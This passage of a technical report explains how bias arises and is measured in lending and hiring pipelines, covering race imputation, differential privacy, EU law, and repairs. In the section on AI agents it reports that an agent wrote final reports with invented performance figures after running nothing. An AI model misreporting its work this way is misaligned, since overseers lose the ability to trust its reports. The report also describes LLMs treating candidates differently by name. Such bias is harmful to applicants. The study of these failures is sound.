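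That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to premiums. The gap in actual premiums between the labelled groups was $3.42, which is too large, because both the premium and the race estimate depend on address. A white voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to get the label "Black" and also pays that area's premium. Controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment left gaps of $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. This data probably exaggerates the problem, because the premiums are quotes for one standard driver and vary only with postcode, age and sex.

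McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found an error in the opposite direction. In the same state, the share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and white voters. The most popular BISG estimate put the difference at 24.1 points. That estimate counts a person with an 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black voter, rather than labelling them as one race.

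An extreme case shows why this can hide a gap. Suppose a group of applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, and half are Black and half white. The lender approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black ones. BISG gives them all the same race probabilities, so the estimated approval rate is 70% for both races.

The direction of the error thus depends on whether outcomes differ by race mainly because people live in different places, or differ even among neighbours. An examiner without the true data usually cannot tell which is true. A lender that also makes mortgages could test the method on its mortgage applicants, whose race it must record, although they may differ from people who want personal loans.

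McCartan and colleagues also offer a correction, BIRDiE, which raised the estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race, location and other recorded characteristics are taken into account. The assumption is plausible for party registration, but it would fail if a loan officer turned people down because of their names, which is a kind of bias the test should catch.

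*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) notes that the usual published margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the estimates of people's race, which makes results look more certain than they are.

### Doing without the data

Given these errors, a lender might prefer to hold no data on race, but it then could not tell whether dropping an input had narrowed or widened the gap between groups. Holding no such data removes the risk of its theft or misuse, and may be sensible for a system with little effect on people. The lender can still compare approval rates by postcode, drop inputs that look like proxies, and learn from what others have found. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* describes Veale and Binns's suggestion of online platforms where organisations share such knowledge.

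### Differential privacy

If an organisation does collect sensitive data, it can limit what its results reveal about any one person. The standard definition of such a limit is differential privacy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, state it as follows. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible outputs:

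Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. Differential privacy does not hide facts about whole groups, so it is compatible with a bias test.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, meets this definition using only a coin. Suppose a lender wants to know what share of its applicants are disabled. Each applicant flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Her answer is true with probability 0.75.

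A disabled applicant answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and any other applicant with probability 0.25. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No extra allowance is needed, so δ is zero.

If p is the true share of disabled applicants, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. If 40% answer "yes", the estimate of p is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. A single answer proves little about the applicant who gave it, because only 56% of the people who say "yes" are disabled.

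Randomised answers require a larger sample for the same precision. With 1,000 truthful answers, the 95% margin of error around 30% would be ±2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 randomised answers it is ±6.1 points, and the lender would need about 4,600 people to bring it back to ±2.8. The increase is larger for rare characteristics. If only 2% of applicants are disabled, the lender needs 39 times as many people as it would with truthful answers. Stronger privacy also requires a larger sample. If people tell the truth with probability 0.55, ε falls to 0.2, but measuring a true share of 30% equally well takes 119 times as many people as with truthful answers.

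Randomised answers make a disparity look smaller than it is, as BISG's errors can. In the 30% example, 56% of those who say "yes" are disabled, as are 12.5% of those who say "no". If the lender approves disabled applicants 10 points less often than others, approval rates for the "yes" and "no" groups will differ by only 4.4 points. The lender can recover the true 10-point gap because it knows how often answers are false and that the coin flip is unrelated to the loan. With BISG, it knows neither the error rate nor whether the errors are related to the loan. The correction again requires more data. The previous section's requirement of 1,400 creditworthy applicants of each sex would rise to about 5,600 with randomised answers.

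LinkedIn rejected an early design that would have randomised members' survey answers and stored them, because the company would have kept a table in which some members' race was deliberately recorded incorrectly.

Much less noise is needed if people trust someone to hold their true answers. The holder can count the disabled applicants and add a random error to the total before releasing it. One person changes the count by at most one, so for an ε of 1.1 the error can have a standard deviation of only 1.3 people, compared with about 27 for the coin flips among 1,000 applicants. This smaller error is a good technical argument for using a trusted third party.

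### Private training can cost small groups more

A trained model can also reveal facts about the people in its training data, through its outputs or explanations of them. The usual protection for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD). Training adjusts a model's settings in small steps, and each example's gradient is the direction and size of its influence on a step. DPSGD shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a set limit, then adds random noise.

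Differentially private training limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise, and both changes can harm a small group. A model tends to fit the majority first, so it still makes errors on members of a small group, and their gradients are often longer. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 4 is cut to a quarter of its length, while one of length 0.8 is unchanged. A small group also has fewer examples to outweigh the noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports this explanation mathematically for simple networks, and identifies differences in the size of the groups' features as a further cause.

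Bagdasaryan and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2019, in models that classified faces by sex and age and in others that classified tweets by sentiment. Later studies found it even with weak privacy guarantees, and sometimes in groups that were not small. In 2023, however, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that much of the damage came from reusing training settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for non-private models.

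Demelius and colleagues tested that claim on six datasets, mostly with an ε of 5. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. The gap in precision widened on only one. Retuning the settings for the private model raised overall accuracy on every dataset and narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but returned it to the non-private level on only one. This tuning also uses the data repeatedly, which weakens privacy somewhat. The study compared men with women, people with and without vision difficulties, faces with and without glasses, and two handwritten digits, so the size of the effect for ethnic minorities remains uncertain.

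*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) examined smaller subgroups in models that also used bias-reduction techniques. Most subgroups kept acceptable accuracy under private training, but in a comparison by race on the COMPAS data, one underrepresented subgroup lost up to 49%. With an ε of 5, none of the five techniques kept that subgroup's privacy risk as low as that of other subgroups, either.

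Some methods partly remedy this problem. One variant of DPSGD scales all gradients down together, which preserves their directions. Demelius and colleagues found that it narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets and rarely did harm. Another approach adjusts the clipping limit during training but never lets it fall below a set minimum, so that small groups' gradients keep more of their influence. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports significantly better accuracy for the worst-served class with this method.

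A lender that uses data on race or disability only to test its model can avoid the problem by adding the noise to the test results rather than to training.

### What European law now allows

In July 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package. The article replaces a narrower permission that covered only providers of high-risk systems.

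Its first paragraph lets these providers "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, but only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The permission already applies, although the Act's main duties for systems like credit scoring begin only in December 2027.

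Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
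- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions are awkward for a lender. If it deletes its data on disability after correcting a bias, it will need new data for the next six-monthly test. The ban on access by other parties also appears to prevent the lender from giving sensitive data to a trusted third party. The third party could perhaps collect the data from applicants itself, but it would need its own legal basis, since Article 4a covers only providers and deployers. The article also does not make applicants answer, so a low response rate would remain a problem.

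Synthetic data, invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones, may not be an adequate substitute. Someone still needs real sensitive data to produce it, and the imitation can be worse for small groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling each group separately generally made data quality more equal across groups. With strong differential privacy, however, the same approach produced less useful data and put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size. A lender with few disabled applicants may therefore have good reason to say it needs the real records.

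The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, objects to the wider permission. In a briefing on the agreed text, EDF (2026) argues that employers, public bodies and companies could now use health data without consent, and would often judge for themselves whether they needed it. It also doubts that a ban on re-use will work if nobody checks compliance. Networks of European equality and human rights bodies warned that large-scale collection of sensitive data could become normal. More than 80 children's organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data, but Article 4a does not exclude it.

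The EU's data protection authorities had given a partial reply in January, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that using sensitive data puts the people it describes at risk, but noted that uncorrected bias may be a wider risk to everyone the system later assesses. They added that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. The new regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a service. The authorities therefore supported the extension in principle, if it covered only sufficiently serious harms and kept the test of strict necessity.

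The European Commission had proposed the weaker "necessary", and the Council and Parliament restored "strictly", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That answers part of EDF's objection, but organisations are still the first to judge whether they need the data. Article 4a does not require them to get approval from an authority first, so a regulator who disagrees may find out only from the records, after the organisation has used the data.

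## Finding and reducing bias at each stage of the pipeline

Suppose a lender finds that it approves a smaller share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. This comparison does not show what causes the gap. The definition of default, the way engineers filled in missing incomes, and the approval threshold could each produce it, and each would need a different correction.

Teams often try to reduce bias without first finding where in the pipeline it arises. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers tend to pick a fairness measure somewhat arbitrarily and adjust the data or the model until the figure improves. This can leave the cause in place, or even widen the gap between groups. They reviewed about 1,000 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found some 300 that dealt with a particular stage of the pipeline. These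 papers also concentrated on modelling, especially on ways to reduce bias at that stage, and few covered the decision to build, the choice of target or monitoring after launch.

Finding the cause is also difficult. Black and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, who heard a lecture on pipelines and then tried to explain a harm of their choice. One group blamed a child welfare tool's bias against Black families on its having only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how that would raise those families' risk scores. Several others blamed "biased data" and proposed more data as the remedy. A half-hour exercise in one class is weak evidence about practitioners, but Black and colleagues say it matches their experience of working with them.

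### The target and its labels

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as visits from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, without using race, and the hospital automatically marked those in the top 3% for extra care.

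The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Patients who get less treatment have lower bills, so a ranking by cost puts them below others who are no sicker.

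The researchers simulated a correction that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could do this, because the simulation used each patient's actual later health. They therefore also trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest:

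| Top 3% of patients, as ranked by | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Predicted chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does better on the outcome it was built to predict, so the better choice depends on whether the hospital wants to find expensive patients or sick ones.

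To detect this fault, an examiner must compare a second measure, closer to the real aim, across groups at the same score. A check against cost alone would have found almost nothing wrong. A lender whose model predicts missed payments could compare its eventual losses on each group instead. If borrowers in group B often pay a few days late but clear their debts, the model will overstate the risk of lending to them.

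Human review did little to correct the hospital's program. Doctors could consider anyone in the top 45% of scores for enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have made the share of Black patients 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

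The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Even the form of a prediction target can affect whom a model selects. Black and colleagues cite research on tax audits in which models that predicted the amount of misreported tax selected very different people from models that predicted whether that amount exceeded a limit.

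### Sampling

Groups that a lender rarely accepted in the past have few records in its training data. A model fitted to only a few people from a group can mistake their quirks for general patterns, so it makes more errors on new applicants from that group. Engineers can test for this by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and plotting accuracy for each group. If accuracy for the small group is still rising when all the data is used, more records should help. If it has levelled off below the other group's, the cause may be inputs that predict poorly for the small group. Black and colleagues report that larger datasets do not always narrow the gaps.

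Some routine sampling steps make a shortage of data on a minority group worse. Defaults are rare, so engineers may discard repaid loans at random until the two outcomes are equally common, a step called undersampling. If 9,500 of 10,000 borrowers repaid, the engineers keep 500 of those 9,500 records, or one in 19. A minority group with 380 repaid loans would then have about 20. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that undersampling may have undesired effects on fairness. An alternative is to keep every record and give more weight to the rare outcome.

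### Cleaning and missing values

Data cleaning can raise or lower a model's measured fairness. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) trained and tested 26,400 models on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They compared models with and without three kinds of automatic cleaning: filling in missing values, replacing outliers, and reversing labels that software flagged as wrong. Each setup covered 100 models, and they counted only statistically significant changes.

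The table gives the share of setups in which cleaning improved or worsened each measure, for groups defined by sex, race or age alone.

| Cleaning step | Accuracy: better / worse | Equal true positive rates: better / worse | Equal precision: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 44% / 13% | 15% / 37% | 31% / 22% |
| Outliers | 22% / 48% | 4% / 49% | 15% / 24% |
| Labels | 62% / 24% | 81% / 5% | 33% / 48% |

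Judged by accuracy alone, filling in missing values looked successful, but it was more than twice as likely to make true positive rates less equal between groups as to make them more equal. The results also depended on which groups were compared. Between people disadvantaged on two attributes, such as Black women, and people advantaged on both, filling in missing values made precision more equal in 52% of setups and less equal in 6%. The label results come from only 21 setups. Nobody knows which records in these datasets were wrong, so the experiment can show the effects of the automatic repairs but not the effects of accurate data.

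To keep data cleaning from making a model less fair, developers can try several cleaning methods and compare the results by group. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, fairness measure and type of data error, Guha and colleagues found at least one method that did not make fairness worse. When a categorical value such as occupation was missing, filling it with a placeholder like "unknown" improved fairness most often, perhaps because the model can then use the fact that the value is missing. In their Californian census data, for example, people under 18 have no recorded occupation because the question does not apply to them.

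### Features and proxies

Leaving race out of the hospital program did not prevent a racial gap, because the label differed by race. Inputs can also act as proxies for group membership. To check for this, engineers can train a second model to predict each applicant's group from the lender's inputs and see whether it does much better than chance.

To decide which proxies to remove, the lender should drop one input at a time, retrain the model, and record the changes in accuracy and in the gap in approval rates between groups. This is more useful than removing every proxy, which could mean losing even income, since it may also differ by group. Suppose that dropping the postcode lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and narrows the approval gap from 14 points to 9, while dropping existing debt lowers accuracy by 4 points and narrows the gap by only one. The lender then has good reason to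 drop the postcode and keep existing debt.

An input can also mean different things for different groups. Years in the current job may predict the finances of a woman who has taken maternity leave less accurately than those of a man who has not. Removing the input would lose information about everyone, so adding another, such as rent payment history, may be better. Black and colleagues found little research on this problem.

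A biased label makes it harder to choose inputs. For example, distance from a clinic might help predict a patient's medical bills because people who live far away get less care. A model that uses distance could then predict costs more accurately but be worse at finding sick people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies.

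### The training objective and the threshold

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records, so the largest groups influence the model most. If 95% of the records come from group A and 5% from group B, a change that lowers A's error rate by one percentage point improves the average even if it raises B's by 18 points. Engineers can detect this by measuring each group's error rate separately, then change the training objective or try another type of model. In the 2019 study of data preparation, random forests, which combine many decision trees, made more discriminatory predictions than single trees.

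A lender usually chooses its threshold to maximize profit or limit the number of loans. If more of group B's applicants narrowly miss the threshold, a small change in it can have a large effect on the gap between groups. Calculating the fairness measures at every plausible threshold, as Chouldechova did for COMPAS, shows how much the gap depends on the threshold. Moving the threshold for everyone may reduce the gap enough, and it still treats applicants with the same score alike.

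### Feedback from past decisions

Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so a model can keep making the same mistaken refusals no matter how often it is retrained. More data of the same kind will not reveal these errors.

A lender can test its risk estimates by approving a random sample of applicants who fall just short of the approval cutoff. Suppose it makes 200 such loans in group B to people with an estimated 12% risk of default. It should expect about 24 defaults. If only 10 occur, the estimates are too high for these applicants, and the new records will help correct them. The experiment costs money and harms the borrowers who default, so the lender should keep it small and exclude people whose estimated risk is very high.

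### Three kinds of repair

Sometimes the lender cannot remove the cause of the bias, for example because it has only old decisions to train on. Engineers can then reweight the data, constrain the training or adjust the thresholds.

**Reweighting** gives some training records more influence than others. Suppose a lender's only labels are the past decisions of its loan officers, who approved 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. The lender believes the officers were biased and wants to break the link between group and label. A standard formula for each record's weight is:

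weight = (share in the group × share with the label) / share with both

Group A makes up 50% of the records, 40% of the records are labeled "approved", and 25% of all records belong to approved members of group A. The weight for approved members of group A is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
| A, refused | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
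| B, approved | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, refused | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 40%. During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each record by the weight, so a mistake on an approved member of group B counts for more. The model may still use proxies for group membership, and its approval rates for the two groups may differ. If the labels recorded actual repayment instead, the same weights would train the model to predict that both groups repay equally often, so it would underestimate the risk of lending to group B.

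**Constrained training** adds a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

total = error rate + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how heavily a gap counts against a model. Suppose one model has an error rate of 14% and a 14-point gap, and another has an error rate of 14.5% and an 8-point gap. With λ at zero, training selects the more accurate model. With λ at 0.1, the error rate plus λ times the gap is 15.4 for the first model and 15.3 for the second, so training selects the second. The lender needs group data for training but can leave it out of its decisions.

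**Adjusting thresholds** gives each group its own cut-off without changing the model. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with an estimated risk of default of up to 10%, which approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A but only 70% (210 of 300) in group B. Raising the limit for group B to 12% lets in another 34 people with an average risk of 11%. If the estimates are right, about 30 of them will repay and 4 will default, and group B's true positive rate will also reach 80%.

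This is easy to do and measure, but the lender now approves an applicant from group B with an 11% risk and refuses one from group A with the same risk. That may be disparate treatment. Black and colleagues note that regulators dismiss many of the repairs researchers propose because of such legal concerns.

### Equally accurate models and less discriminatory alternatives

Developers can often reduce a gap between groups without using anyone's group in a decision. For most prediction problems, many different models are about equally accurate. Inputs contain overlapping information, so a model that relies on income may predict repayment as well as one that relies on savings, but make its mistakes on different people. Random choices during training have a similar effect. Tests also have limited precision. With 2,000 applicants, a measured accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage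 points.

Take the model from the earlier worked example, which had 1,000 applicants in each group, and an invented competitor:

| | Original model | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 280 | 280 |
| Approved from group A | 450 | 430 |
| Approved from group B | 310 | 350 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 640 | 650 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 120 | 130 |

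Both models are 86% accurate, but only the competitor passes the four-fifths rule. However, its true positive rates differ between groups, at 78% in group A and 87% in group B, while the original's is 80% in both. The competitor also approves ten more loans that are repaid and ten more that default, so a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would make less money with it.

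A less discriminatory alternative is a model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Where the law recognises disparate impact, a company may have to adopt such an alternative if one exists. To search for one, engineers build many candidate models, discard those that perform too poorly and compare the disparities of the rest. They need data on people's group membership to make this comparison, but the chosen model can score people without it.

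In 2020 the online lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate Upstart's model. The law firm found a legally relevant gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. It then tested models with different combinations of inputs and found one with less disparity and somewhat lower performance. Relman Colfax argued that the loss was acceptable, but there is no settled rule for how much performance a lender must give up. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before it ended. Black and colleagues think a search across the whole pipeline might have found a good alternative faster. This is plausible, since changing the label made a large difference in the hospital case.

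### What repairs cost and whether they last

The effect on accuracy varies with the repair and the data. In 23 of their 40 cases, Guha and colleagues found a cleaning method that improved fairness, and in 17 they found one that improved both fairness and accuracy. Black and colleagues describe an automatic method designed to select only inputs that raised accuracy without reducing fairness, yet accuracy fell considerably.

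Such figures also depend on what counts as a correct answer. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue that accuracy measured on biased data is itself biased. If loan officers wrongly refused members of group B, a model that approves them will disagree with the labels and look less accurate, even if every one of them would repay. They suggest that fairness and accuracy could support each other on unbiased data. The first claim is sound, but the second is harder to use because someone has to decide what the data would have looked like without the bias, usually with no record to check against.

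An improvement may also be partly luck. In the earlier worked example, the gap in true positive rates had a margin of error of about 5.7 points. Suppose a lender tries 20 models that all have a true gap of 5 points. If their measurement errors were independent, the best-looking model would on average appear to have almost no gap. These errors are related when the models are tested on the same people, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but a long search would still tend to find an improvement that disappears on new applicants. The lender should therefore confirm its choice on data not used in the search.

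### When the pipeline contains a bought-in language model

Many employers and lenders now buy access to a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to summarise or score applications. They usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so they cannot use most of the checks above. Testers instead submit pairs of inputs that differ only in a name or another cue to identity, and compare the outputs. Economists have long tested employers the same way, using fictitious résumés.

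Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for entry-level American jobs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered "yes" for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total, is close to the gap among human employers in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications.

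Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of the models caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

A small net gap can hide a larger number of affected people. Google's Gemma 4 favoured Black names by a net 0.67 points, or about 160 pairs, but the name changed its answer in 547 pairs.

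Results also depend on what the tester asks for. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. It tested five models on them, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, average salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

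However, the male and female versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. For instance, the men were described as "decisive" and the women as "empathetic". A follow-up on 300 résumés used identical descriptions for both. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. A model might therefore invite women to interview slightly more often and still suggest lower pay for them, so an employer that uses it for both tasks has to test both.

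How the pairs are constructed also matters. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a design that keeps the surname the same for men and women within each racial group, so surname cannot explain a difference between the sexes. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds résumés with no name. Some models rated named candidates lower than the nameless version and others rated them higher, which a comparison between two named candidates can miss.

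Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that even careful experiments with names can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of identity are as easy to change as a name. For example, a model that ignores names may still penalise a career break.

An employer that finds a gap can remove names before the model processes applications, use the model only to extract facts, or buy a different model. Telling the model to be fair may not work. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Because the direction of bias changed between model generations, the employer also needs to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

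### When an AI agent writes the pipeline

When a language model writes the pipeline, the choices described in this section may happen without any person making them. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to write prediction code for tasks such as credit scoring, with a list of inputs they could use. On average, the code used a given sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, in about 88% of cases. When the same models wrote explicit if–then rules instead, the figure was about 59%, so a reviewer who looks only for openly discriminatory rules will miss much of the problem.

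The models used the listed attributes selectively. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. The study measured which inputs the code used, not whether outcomes were unequal, and using some of the attributes, such as age in insurance, may be lawful in some places. Still, a lender that accepted such code without reading it could unknowingly use race in credit decisions.

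*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) defines code as biased if its decision logic treats different values of a sensitive attribute unequally while everything else stays the same. A reviewer can test for this by running the program on pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. This would catch the direct use of sex, but not a proxy for it.

Asking an agent for fairness can produce code that looks right but does not help. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) had two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, build systems to recognise skin cancer. The agents trained their models on more than 17,000 images, and the researchers tested the results on 656 images from a separate source, balanced between light and dark skin. They ran each agent seven times on each of four instructions, which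 ranged from one that did not mention fairness to one that named a fairness measure and suggested repairs.

With the most detailed instruction, every AIDE pipeline monitored fairness and tried to improve it, often by reweighting. These efforts brought no gain on the new images. The models were often little better than chance at telling malignant images from benign ones for the darkest skin, and giving those records extra weight could not make up for what the models had failed to learn. Pipelines written by human experts performed better, and their performance was more equal across skin tones. The fairest of them removed duplicate and poor-quality images and chose among saved versions of the model based on both overall performance and the gap between skin tones. The comparison does not show how much each step contributed.

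The agents relied mainly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and agents built on current models may do better. But one failure would be serious in any agent. Because of a software fault, some AIDE runs finished without successfully executing any pipeline, and the agent still wrote final reports with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues had to fix the software before running the experiment. A lender that commissions a pipeline from an agent should run the finished program itself, on applicants whose records the agent never had access to.

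## Explaining how the pipeline reaches its outputs

A lender can pass every fairness test that compares groups and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her. She wants to know whether the lender had the right facts about her and what would have changed the result. Other people need explanations for different purposes. A developer looking for faults wants to know whether the model relies on something it should ignore, such as the branch that took the application. An auditor has to check the lender's account of its model against thousands of decisions. A loan officer must decide whether to overrule the model's score.

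The lender can explain an output in two ways. It can use a model simple enough to read, or it can keep an opaque model and apply a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation.

### Models simple enough to read

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant two points for each missed payment in the past year, three points if debt payments take more than 40% of her income, and one point if she has been in her job for less than a year. The lender refuses anyone with four points or more. An applicant with one missed payment and debt payments at 45% of her income has five points, and she can check the sum herself.

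Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She calls it a myth that this necessarily reduces accuracy. Where the data consists of meaningful inputs such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped more, because they exposed problems in the data that the team could correct. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that it is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on little more than age and the number of past crimes. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If staff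 mistype 1% of entries at random, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model would be the model. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's decisions may use different inputs. Age and criminal record correlate with race in American data, so a rule based on race could imitate a model that never uses race. Such a rule would give a defendant the wrong reason for his high score. Rudin believes ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. ProPublica's comparison of error rates does not depend on that formula.

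Rudin's case is strongest for tables of well-understood inputs. She thinks image models can also have some readable parts without losing accuracy, but nobody can read a large language model the way they can read a points table. Rudin also acknowledges that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a model made of three simple rules.

Making a model readable does not necessarily help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that worked identically but differed in their number of inputs and whether their workings were visible. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its outputs, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were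 also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

That result concerns people who use a score to make decisions. A developer or auditor with time to study the model should still find a biased rule more easily if they can read the model's rules directly. Amsterdam chose a readable model for its welfare checks. A lender with a few dozen well-understood inputs should probably try a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it is clearly more accurate.

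### Shapley values

Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members.

Suppose a model predicts default from income and postcode. With neither input known, the predicted risk is 0.20, the average for all applicants. For one applicant, the predicted risk is 0.30 with only her income known, 0.40 with only her postcode known, and 0.60 with both. The software calculates the 0.30 by keeping her income fixed and averaging the model's predictions over other people's postcodes.

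The amount that each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over every order:

| Order in which the inputs become known | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

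Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half, as in the table.

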